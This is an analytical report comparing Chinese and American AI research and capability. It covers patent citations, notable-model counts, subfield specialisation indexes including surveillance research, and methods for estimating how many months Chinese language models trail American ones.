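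Stanford HAI provides a fairer comparison that accounts for each patent's age. About ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. The gap may reflect citation practices as well as quality, since American applicants must disclose the earlier inventions they know about and tend to cite many American patents.

Fang and colleagues found that in both China and the United States, AI patents were worth more to investors than other patents were. They measured how much a company's share price moved, compared with the market, in a short period around the grant of each patent. They were testing a harsher objection, that Chinese officials set patent targets and pay subsidies, which leads people to file patents nobody needs.

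This is decent evidence that listed Chinese companies aren't just collecting subsidies. The average patent was still worth more in the United States, though, and a premium over other Chinese patents means little if those patents are poor. SCCEI goes too far in saying the finding also covers patents held by universities, since universities have no share price.

Fang and colleagues looked at whose AI patents China's private companies cite, adjusting for how many patents each type of owner has and scaling the scores to add up to one. Private companies scored 0.467, state-owned companies 0.321, and universities and other research institutions 0.212. Because the last two add up to 0.533, Fang and colleagues conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on each other's.

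The conclusion doesn't follow. With three types of owner, companies with no preference would give each a score of 0.333, so the state sector's two scores would add up to 0.667. The actual total is 0.533, so private companies cite the state sector less than its number of patents would predict. Per patent, they cite universities and research institutions less than half as often as they cite one another. By the same calculation, companies in the United States cite institutions about nine tenths as often as they cite one another.

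The result fits the doubts of Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who told Fortune (2026) that few Chinese university patents reach the market and few are filed abroad. Filing abroad costs money, so owners mostly do it for inventions they expect to earn from. However, *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) used four text-based measures to judge patents in critical technologies and found no decline in Chinese quality relative to American as patent numbers rose. Both could be right, because a patent can describe an original invention that never becomes a product.

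There is also some disagreement about who learns from whom. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that China relies more on American inventions. They use a ratio that corrects for home citation and for the number of patents available to cite:

(citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

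Fang and colleagues compared how often Chinese patents cite American patents and Chinese ones, adjusting for the number of each available to cite. For example, if Chinese AI patents made 20 citations to a stock of 100 American patents and 80 to a stock of 200 Chinese ones, the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. They would be citing an American patent half as often as a Chinese one. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The study found that the ratio is higher for Chinese AI patents than for other Chinese patents, while the equivalent ratio for American patents is lower in AI than in other fields.

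The corrected measure is a better guide to dependence than raw counts, because a country whose inventors customarily list more references will cite every country more. In the corrected data, citations between China and the United States have also grown in both directions since about 2005, despite the political tension.

### Notable models

Counts of notable models cover company work that papers and patents miss. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five.

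Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. The criterion of advancing the state of the art favours whichever country is already ahead, because a model that matches last year's best for a tenth of the price doesn't meet it. The citation criterion helps developers who publish papers and release weights, as many Chinese companies do. Citations take time to accumulate, so Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years.

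Those additions can be large. Stanford HAI's previous report listed 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. According to the 2026 report, which uses a February 2026 version of the list, every major region released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024. China's 2024 total must therefore now be above 30, at least double the 15 first reported. Comparing the old 2024 figures (40 and 15) with the new 2025 figures (50 and 30) overstates China's gains in 2025, and the new figures may also change.

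The count also depends on how companies divide their work into separate releases. OpenAI released 19 of the 2025 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and each model counts as one, whether it was a major advance or a smaller version of an existing system. If OpenAI had released half as many, the American lead would have shrunk from 20 models to about ten, with no change in what the best American model could do.

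## Computer vision, robotics and other subfields

National totals for AI combine work that has little in common, such as finding tumours on scans, translating documents and steering robots. CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* argues for comparing countries subfield by subfield. People who do this often conclude that China is strong in computer vision and the United States in language. China publishes far more vision papers than any other country and concentrates on the subject, but the evidence that it also builds better vision systems is weaker.

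### How a paper gets its subfield

AI has no agreed classification of subfields, so analysts train software to sort papers, usually from the title and abstract. A paper can belong to several subfields. For example, research on captioning photographs belongs to both vision and language. ETO assigns each paper in its country tracker to up to three subfields, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025).

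Stanford HAI's classifier gave the computer vision label to 118,490 of about 258,000 AI papers from 2024, or 46%. Stanford HAI's figure of 22.4% for vision is easy to misread because it is a share of all labels, and the classifier attached about 529,000 of them, or roughly two per paper.

Sources also define subfields differently. Stanford HAI found only 5,010 robotics papers worldwide in 2024, while ETO counts 64,020 from China alone between 2019 and 2024, an average of more than 10,000 a year. Stanford HAI's count is probably lower because it starts from computer science papers, and a lot of robotics research is classified as engineering. A broad count, however, can include robotics that isn't really AI. CSET's *Concentrations of AI-Related Topics in Research* gives the example of robotic arms that people operate by hand. Comparisons between countries are therefore safer when both figures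 come from the same source.

ETO's Research Almanac, which uses whole counting, is the most useful single source here. The latest edition covers papers from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Almanac includes only English-language research and isn't suited to deciding which country is "ahead".

### The specialisation index

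A country with a quarter of the world's AI papers will probably have about a quarter of the papers in most subfields. To find out what it concentrates on, analysts can compare its mix of papers with the world's:

specialisation index = (subfield's share of the country's AI papers) ÷ (subfield's share of the world's AI papers)

An index above 1 means that the country concentrates on the subfield. For Chinese computer vision the calculation goes like this:

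1. China has 459,932 AI papers in the Almanac, according to ETO, and 201,008 vision papers, according to ETO. Vision is therefore 43.7% of its AI research.
2. ETO credits China with 25% of the world's AI papers and 35% of its vision papers. The world totals must then be about 1.84 million and 574,000, which makes vision 31.2% of AI research worldwide.
3. 43.7 ÷ 31.2 = 1.4.

China accounts for 35% of computer vision papers and 25% of all AI papers. Dividing the first share by the second gives an index of 1.4, though the true figure could be from 1.35 to 1.45 because ETO rounds its percentages. The American index is about 0.8.

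Unlike a plain publication share, the index isn't distorted by papers with no known country, as long as the country is missing as often for Chinese vision papers as for other Chinese papers. The index compares China with a world total that includes China's own papers. Compared with only the rest of the world's papers, China's index for vision would be about 1.6.

China can lead a subfield without specialising in it. In ETO's autonomy category, which covers self-driving technology and groups of cooperating machines, China narrowly leads with 19% of papers to the United States' 18%. But China has 25% of all AI papers, so its index for autonomy is only 0.8.

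| ETO category, 2019–2024 | China's share of papers | US share of papers | China's index | US index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 25% | 14% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computer vision | 35% | 11% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Large language models | 29% | 15% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Robotics | 26% | 15% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Autonomy | 19% | 18% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| AI in medicine | 15% | 21% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

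The United States scores above 1 in every subfield here except vision, partly because vision is nearly a third of all AI research, so a country that does relatively little of it has to do relatively more in other subfields. The index measures how a country divides its research among subfields, not the quality or quantity of that research. In robotics, for example, the American index is slightly higher than the Chinese one, but China publishes 1.7 times as many papers.

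### Is China strong in vision?

China has produced 3.2 computer vision papers for every American one. It also leads among the most-cited 10% of each year's vision papers, with ETO crediting 44% of them to China and 20% to the United States.

American vision papers are still more likely to be highly cited, with about 18% reaching the top-cited group compared with 12.6% of Chinese ones. For AI as a whole the figures are 16.4% and 13.0%, so the American advantage per paper is larger in vision. China leads in influential vision papers because it publishes so many. Citations from within China may also contribute to its lead, since more than a third of the people who could cite a vision paper work there.

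Chinese and American companies are much closer to parity in vision papers than the two countries are. Of the ten companies with the most vision papers, five are Chinese and five are American. The Chinese five (Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime, Baidu and Huawei) wrote 5,412 papers and the American five wrote 4,779. Microsoft's papers average twice as many citations as Tencent's. SenseTime, which specialises in vision, is fifth on this list but isn't among the ten companies with the most AI papers overall. If paper counts are any guide to products, the company counts are probably a better guide than the national ones, and they show a lead far smaller than three to one.

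The main vision conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), gives a more selective sample, having accepted 2,878 of 13,008 submissions in 2025. Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists the most common affiliations as Peking University (412), Zhejiang University (383), Tsinghua University (359) and the American company Meta (275). Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* lists Google second with 360, but Google was not in the top four in 2025.

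Chinese universities evidently bring some of the largest groups to CVPR, but the United States could still have as many papers as China, or more, from many smaller groups. The figures may also be counts of authors rather than papers, in which case one paper by ten people at Peking University would add ten to the university's total.

An older figure for the whole country comes from a 2020 *South China Morning Post* report, described in Computer Weekly's *China lags the US in computer vision*. The report found that China accounted for 39% of papers submitted to that year's CVPR. The conference rejects roughly three quarters of submissions, so this figure doesn't show China's share of accepted papers. The report also put the United States ahead in vision talent, with 2,219 scholars to China's 190. That few researchers could hardly have written 39% of the submissions, so the report must have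 been counting a small elite.

The most direct evidence of whose face recognition software works best, which papers can't show, comes from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers from any country can submit software, which NIST runs on photographs they haven't seen before publishing the error rates. Chinese entrants, including the Shanghai company Yitu, ranked at or near the top in the late 2010s. A high ranking shows that a company can build accurate software for this task, but it is little evidence of strength in the rest of computer vision. A country may also be missing from the top only because its best companies didn't enter.

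Rankings of image and video generators usually rely on blind votes, like the ones Arena collects for text. They measure which pictures or clips people prefer, not how well a model recognises what is in a picture. They also compare only the best few products, so a country could top a ranking with one excellent company and very little published research. The order can change with each release.

Research from MIT and Harvard, summarised by Mind Matters (2023), found that China exports more face recognition technology than the United States. The researchers looked mainly at "smart city" deals, in which face recognition often enhances video surveillance. Exports show that foreign buyers found the products good enough, but sales also depend on price and the seller's willingness to sell to police forces.

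China is strong in vision research, judging by both volume and influence. That doesn't establish a lead in vision products, and whether China has one probably differs between face recognition and video generation.

### How much of it is surveillance

People often explain China's interest in vision by its government's interest in watching people. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a CSET study, measured how much vision research is about surveillance. They used one program to pick out English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and a second to extract the specific task that each paper addressed. Then they counted the papers on six tasks:

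- recognising faces
- re-identifying a person, for example when they pass from one camera to another
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

Only about 14,000 of 260,000 vision papers, or 5.5%, dealt with surveillance. China's share of these papers rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. But surveillance made up just 6% of China's own vision research, against 4% in the United States and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China's specialisation index for surveillance within vision was therefore only about 1.1, which suggests that its large surveillance output was mainly due to the large amount of vision research it published overall.

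China produced more than a third of all computer vision papers, but its share was higher for some tasks. It produced 56% of the papers on re-identifying people and, according to ID Tech Wire's report on the same study, 46% of those on crowd counting and 42% of those on detecting face spoofing. Its share of papers on emotion recognition was 32%, no higher than its share of vision papers overall.

The size of China's lead in surveillance research depends on how papers are counted. Whole counting, which gives each country full credit for every paper it contributed to, gives China 6,293 papers and the United States 1,894, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Acharya and colleagues preferred to split each paper evenly among the countries involved, which gives a ratio of 4.2 to 1. The ratios differ because more than half of the American papers had foreign co-authors. Researchers in China co-wrote 525 of the American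 papers, or 28%.

Researchers who read 100 vision papers for a 2025 study in the journal *Nature* found that 90 extracted data relating to humans, as Clark reported in The Register. This is consistent with the 5.5% figure because a paper can extract data about people without being about any of the six tasks. Acharya and colleagues also deliberately left out general techniques, such as cleaning up grainy images, that are useful to both photographers and police. The 5.5% is a fair estimate of the share of research aimed at surveillance, while the 90% is closer to the share that surveillance could draw on.

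### Why China concentrates on vision

Surveillance papers alone can't explain China's specialisation in computer vision. In 2019, vision accounted for 39% of Chinese AI papers and 30% of the world's, an index of 1.3. Excluding surveillance papers from both vision counts lowers the shares to about 37% and 28%, but the index is still 1.3.

The state could still have had an indirect influence. About half of the vision papers from 2019 dealt with general tasks such as detecting objects, and progress on those also helps police who want better cameras. English-language papers also leave out most of the research closest to the state. A separate CSET study found that the Chinese military and police publish the overwhelming majority of their AI research in Chinese, and that vision is by far the most active subfield of that research. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* also shows clear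 government demand, describing all levels of government adopting AI in pursuit of the goals set in 2017.

It is harder to show that this demand led researchers to choose vision. Acharya and colleagues found that vision's share of Chinese AI research stayed about constant from 2015 to 2019, so the national AI plan of 2017 didn't visibly shift researchers towards it. Demand before 2015 might have done so, but their data don't cover those years.

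Access to data is another proposed explanation. A company that supplies a city's cameras may get footage to train better software, and foreign rivals can't easily obtain it. This might well help companies, but it doesn't explain the papers very well, because academic researchers mostly test their methods on shared public datasets. The most-cited 2019 paper on re-identifying people, by researchers at Chinese institutes, used one such dataset, with pictures from six cameras at a supermarket. Its main lesson was that most of the progress had come from general improvements in training neural networks.

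Commercial demand is the third possible explanation. Computer Weekly reports that vision made up half of China's AI market around 2020 and that Chinese vision companies raised $4.5 billion in venture capital from 2016 to 2018. That money could have attracted researchers to the field, or it could have followed them, since investors like to fund fields where they can find skilled people. Commercial demand also overlaps with state demand, because a vision company's biggest customer may be a city government.

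CSET's study of highly cited research offers some support for both state and industrial demand as influences on Chinese research. It grouped papers that cite one another and found that China's best work was disproportionately in general vision research and in applications to surveillance and industry. The American strengths were in new methods, including transformers (the network design behind today's language models), and in AI ethics and safety. The data, which end in 2019, fit the idea that Chinese researchers pay more attention to practical uses, but they don't show who influenced the researchers' choice of topics.

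Public and private demand is probably a large part of the explanation, though it is still unclear how much of that demand came from surveillance. Companies wrote few of the papers themselves; the five Chinese firms with the most vision research contributed less than 3% of the national total. Any influence customers had must therefore have come mostly through universities, in the form of grants, joint projects and the jobs students hoped to get.

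### Robotics, language and medicine

In the newer Almanac data, robotics makes up 13.9% of Chinese AI research and 14.5% of American. An earlier edition, summarised in ETO's *The state of global AI research*, had suggested that Chinese researchers focused more than Americans on robotics, as well as on vision. Part of the change in robotics could come from ETO's new system for classifying papers.

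However, the number of Chinese robotics papers grew by 86% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 14% for American ones. China also has 34% of the top-cited robotics papers, and the United States has 25%. Honda has the most robotics papers of any company. Three of the five Chinese companies in the top ten are state-owned defence groups, whose papers average about 9 to 13 citations each, compared with 76 for Nvidia's. These figures don't measure how many robots work in Chinese factories, which depends more on manufacturing than on papers.

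In natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, the United States had a slight lead in papers from 2017 to 2022, but China has since passed it. ETO now counts 34,592 papers from China, or 18% of the total, and 29,753 from the United States, or 15%. China's index is only about 0.7, so language is a second case of leading without specialising. The United States still leads in top-cited language papers.

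China has 29% of papers on large language models, according to ETO, and an index of 1.2. Its output of these papers grew by 691% from 2019 to 2024, while American output grew by 288%. China and the United States are nearly level in top-cited papers, at 24% and 22%, although the average American paper gets more than twice as many citations as the average Chinese one. China thus looks weak in the older, broader language category but not in this newer one. Neither set of figures shows how well Chinese chatbots perform.

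It is harder to tell which country leads in speech recognition. China's government considered it a national strength in 2017, but Stanford HAI doesn't list speech separately among the ten leading topics it charts.

Medicine is the largest of the little-noticed American leads in the table. ETO finds that about one in ten AI papers has a medical use, almost as many as deal with language. American institutions appear on 21% of the medical papers and Chinese institutions on 15%.

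### Responsible AI

The largest change in any subfield is in what Stanford HAI calls responsible AI. Stanford HAI counted 322 such papers from China and 788 from the United States in 2024, and 812 from China and 394 from the United States in 2025.

The category is broad in subject and narrow in source. Stanford HAI searched for keywords among the papers accepted at six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two smaller meetings devoted to AI's effects on society, FAccT and AIES. It found 1,521 papers in 2025, on four topics:

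| Topic | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 |

Some papers count under more than one topic. The total can include both a method for keeping hospital records private and a test for racial bias in hiring software, so it is a poor measure of how much work a country does on a specific problem such as preventing a powerful AI system from escaping human control.

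The reversal looks suspiciously large. The number of responsible-AI papers grew by 19% in 2025, yet the share with an American author fell from 62% to 26%. By comparison, the American share of sampled NeurIPS authors took three years to fall by 17 points. The number of responsible-AI papers with an American author also fell by exactly half, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to check the data. The 2025 figures match Stanford HAI's chart for that year, but the 2024 figures appear only in the text, beside a reference to a map of 2019–2025 totals.

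Stanford HAI calls the change sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations. That lead can't explain the change, because China already had it in 2024, when it was behind in responsible AI by more than two to one. A change in how Stanford HAI identified the papers or their countries could account for some of the swing. So could a drop at the AAAI conference, where responsible AI fell from about 13% of papers to 8% in a single year.

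A different count suggests that China was probably catching up around then, but more gradually. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers all kinds of research and not just conference papers, lists 11,829 American papers and 6,772 Chinese papers from 2019 to 2024. American output rose by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States would have published about 2,500 papers in 2024 and China about 2,100, and China would have moved narrowly ahead in 2025. This projection is rough, but it is more plausible than a two-to-one lead appearing within a year.

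ETO's category isn't definitive either. *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no accepted boundaries, so ETO wrote its own definition and refined it by having staff label papers by hand. For now, it is safest to conclude that China's output of safety and responsibility research has grown very quickly, that the United States has produced more in total since 2019, and that the 2025 ranking needs another year of data.

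### When one model does both

The contrast between China's strength in computer vision and America's strength in language processing dates from a time when the two subfields had different methods and different researchers. Many current models are multimodal, meaning that they handle text, images and sometimes sound or video. The transformer design, which CSET counted as an American strength in language research, now underlies many vision systems as well.

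The computer vision conference CVPR received 16,092 submissions in 2026, 24% more than in 2025. According to CVPR's summary of the programme, the areas with the most submissions included image and video generation, multimodal learning, and "vision, language, and reasoning". A researcher in that last area could reasonably count as a vision specialist, a language specialist or both.

Users still choose different models for different jobs. Stanford HAI reports that among the most popular models in 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, text generators accounted for 42% of downloads, image generators for 26% and multimodal generators for 13%. These figures exclude models available only through a company's own service, including many of the leading American ones, so they probably understate how common multimodal systems have become.

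The old division into subfields is still useful for narrow products such as security cameras, factory inspection and medical scanners, where a company needs people who know the specific problem, but it is a poor predictor of who will build the best general model. China's index of 1.4 describes what its researchers worked on between 2019 and 2024, and many of them can now apply that experience to models that also read and write.

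## How far Chinese language models trail American ones

Stanford HAI's 2026 report described the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the American model 2.7% ahead. Less than three weeks later, on 1 May, the US government's AI testing centre estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated Stanford HAI's phrase in October.

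Stanford HAI compared models using votes on which of two answers people preferred. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how many difficult tasks each model could complete. It then calculated the capability lag, which is how long one country's models took to reach a level of ability that the other's had already reached.

### What a lead of 2.7% means

The 2.7% comes from Elo ratings, which Arena calculates from blind votes. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, which was 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's 1,464.

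That percentage means nothing, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, all its predictions would stay the same, but the American lead would become 1.6%. If it took off 1,000 points, the lead would be 8.4%. Only the difference of 39 points has a meaning, which comes from this formula:

chance that a voter prefers model A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. With d = 39, the American model has a 56% chance of winning a vote against the Chinese one.

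That is a small advantage, and Lynch notes that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top several times since early 2025. But a small advantage in votes could hide a large difference in ability. If 90 of every 100 requests are so easy that both models answer them well and split the votes evenly, a stronger model that wins all ten of the hard ones would still get only 55 votes. The Arena result is good evidence that most people would barely notice the difference in ordinary conversation, but much weaker evidence about long or difficult work.

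### Counting the lag in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

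Epoch AI calculates the lag separately for each day:

1. Take the best Chinese model available on that day.
2. Find the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.
3. Count the time since that date.

In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's list was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a score of 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. Scores within one point of each other count as equal, so Qwen3-Max was still behind o3, and the lag in mid-December was eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been about five months, measured from the next clear American improvement in July. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153. The lag on any single day is therefore sensitive to small errors in the scores, and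 the three-year average is more reliable.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. The 14-month maximum came just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Journalists mostly write about the gap when a Chinese company releases a model, which is when the lag is near its lowest.

For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant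 margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore support an estimate of four, six or eight months. The four-month estimate also depends on how precisely Epoch AI has measured each open model, because it is harder to show that a model is behind when the measurement is less precise.

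### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, with a method adapted from item response theory. Exam designers developed the theory to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

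p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out δ, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI presents the abilities as Elo scores, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

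DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Allowing for the margins of error, the true figure is probably between 11 and 18.

Fourteen times the odds doesn't mean 14 times as many tasks:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
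| 1% | 12% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 69% on a test with equal numbers of these three kinds of task. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks in this way, which understates the gap between models on tasks of medium difficulty.

To express the gap in months, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The best American models had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months. That rate multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 every month, so even a short lag means a big difference in ability.

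### Why the choice of tests matters

CAISI's individual results for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from near parity to a very wide gap. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, is a useful third comparison:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% | 90% |
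| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 81% | 73% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security puzzles | 32% | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning strong models solve almost every problem and their scores no longer distinguish them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are about one problem apart on OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems. Even the small model scores at least 90% on both tests. Anyone who looked only at these tests would conclude that China had caught up.

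DeepSeek V4 Pro scores far below GPT-5.5 and close to the small model on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI built and has not published. CAISI saw the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved 40% of the tasks on a security benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%.

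DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro used different benchmarks, on which the model was about level with American models only two months old. The estimated lag was therefore two months or eight, depending on the tests used.

In *How far behind are open models*, Tveit Ihle and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. From July 2024 onwards, the results for Chinese open models alone were almost the same.

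The likely explanation is that developers train on public test questions or very similar tasks. This isn't necessarily cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as standard practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do it too, so it skews the comparison only to the extent that Chinese companies do it more.

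The private results may also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has had some access to one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which would help closed models. Tveit Ihle and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their method also gives longer lags than finding which American model a new one equals, because it counts every threshold the new model passes, including old ones that no open model had reached before.

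### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

The drop from eight months to six in a single spring may overstate the progress, because the two evaluations used different tests. The one in May included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't include that category. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 42% against 44%. Some of the improvement is probably real, because GLM-5.2 did better on the security puzzles, but part of it could come from leaving out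 abstract reasoning, where Chinese models are weak.

CAISI also ran the mathematics tests for GLM-5.2 with a special instruction supplied by Z.ai. Without it, the model scored 5% to 10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between the two countries' best models on these tests.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 arrived a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports that it scored 32% on a security benchmark where GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers described the results as preliminary and based on a small number of tests. The results cover only security, so they don't contradict Kimi K3's first place for website design.

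### Percentages that move too fast

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, has published the most widely quoted series tracking the gap. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), its figure for the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that it had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

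An ordinary test score has a true zero, unlike an Elo score, but the percentage gap between two models' scores still doesn't measure the difference in their ability. If one model solves 95 of 100 tasks and another solves 92, the second solves 3% fewer tasks but fails 60% more often. The percentage gap also shrinks as both countries' models approach the maximum score, even if neither country's models improve relative to the other's.

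Estimates of the gap vary widely between indexes, even for the same month. Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6% reflected the arrival of GLM-5.2. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that month that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, which means GLM-5.2 was about 15% behind.

That index then moved in the opposite direction from Bloomberg Intelligence's series. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai's next model and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap grew from 5% to 28% of the top American score in three months.

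Artificial Analysis changed its method between the August and November figures. Moonshot AI's newer model scored 13 points lower than its older one but is very unlikely to be that much worse, so the new version of the index must be harder. Tom's Hardware includes a test of how often a model makes things up among the added tests, but Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists that test, AA-Omniscience, among the nine already in the index in August. The wider gap must have come from other changes to the index, better American models, or both. The difference between the two figures doesn't show how much each contributed.

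A fixed index would also have a problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can measure every model in the field's history. Old tests become saturated, and new ones are too hard for old models to score on at all. Epoch AI and CAISI partly get around this by using models that took both old and new tests to place the results on one scale.

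### Lags between irregular releases

Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a new Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the release of the American model that scored just below the Chinese one gives a longer lag than counting from the one that scored just above. The third way is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

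scaling01 calculated from early results that Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of two OpenAI models, released on 5 February and 5 March 2026. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

| How to date Kimi K3's lag | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
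| From trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't depend on the accident of which company released a model last week. The drawback is that they treat a sudden improvement as noise until several more models confirm it. The nearest-model method is better for judging one release, and trend lines are better for judging a country. The choice of index made a bigger difference than either, since more than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3.

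All of these lags measure how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese frontier is now. A forward-looking lag is how long Chinese companies will need to reach today's American frontier, which nobody can measure until it happens. scaling01 projects that they will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, around March 2027. That would be a lag of 11 months, with a likely range of roughly nine to 14. The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ and both be right, because a company can release a model so far ahead of the previous best that rivals need much longer to match it.

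### Models that nobody outside can test

Most estimates count from one release to another, but a company may use a model privately for some time first. What people usually want to know is when each country could build something, which requires a correction:

lag in development = lag between releases + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 cautions that they may not have had exactly the version that was launched. If a Chinese company finishes a model that matches it and releases that model a week later, the lag in development will be five weeks longer than the gap between the two launches.

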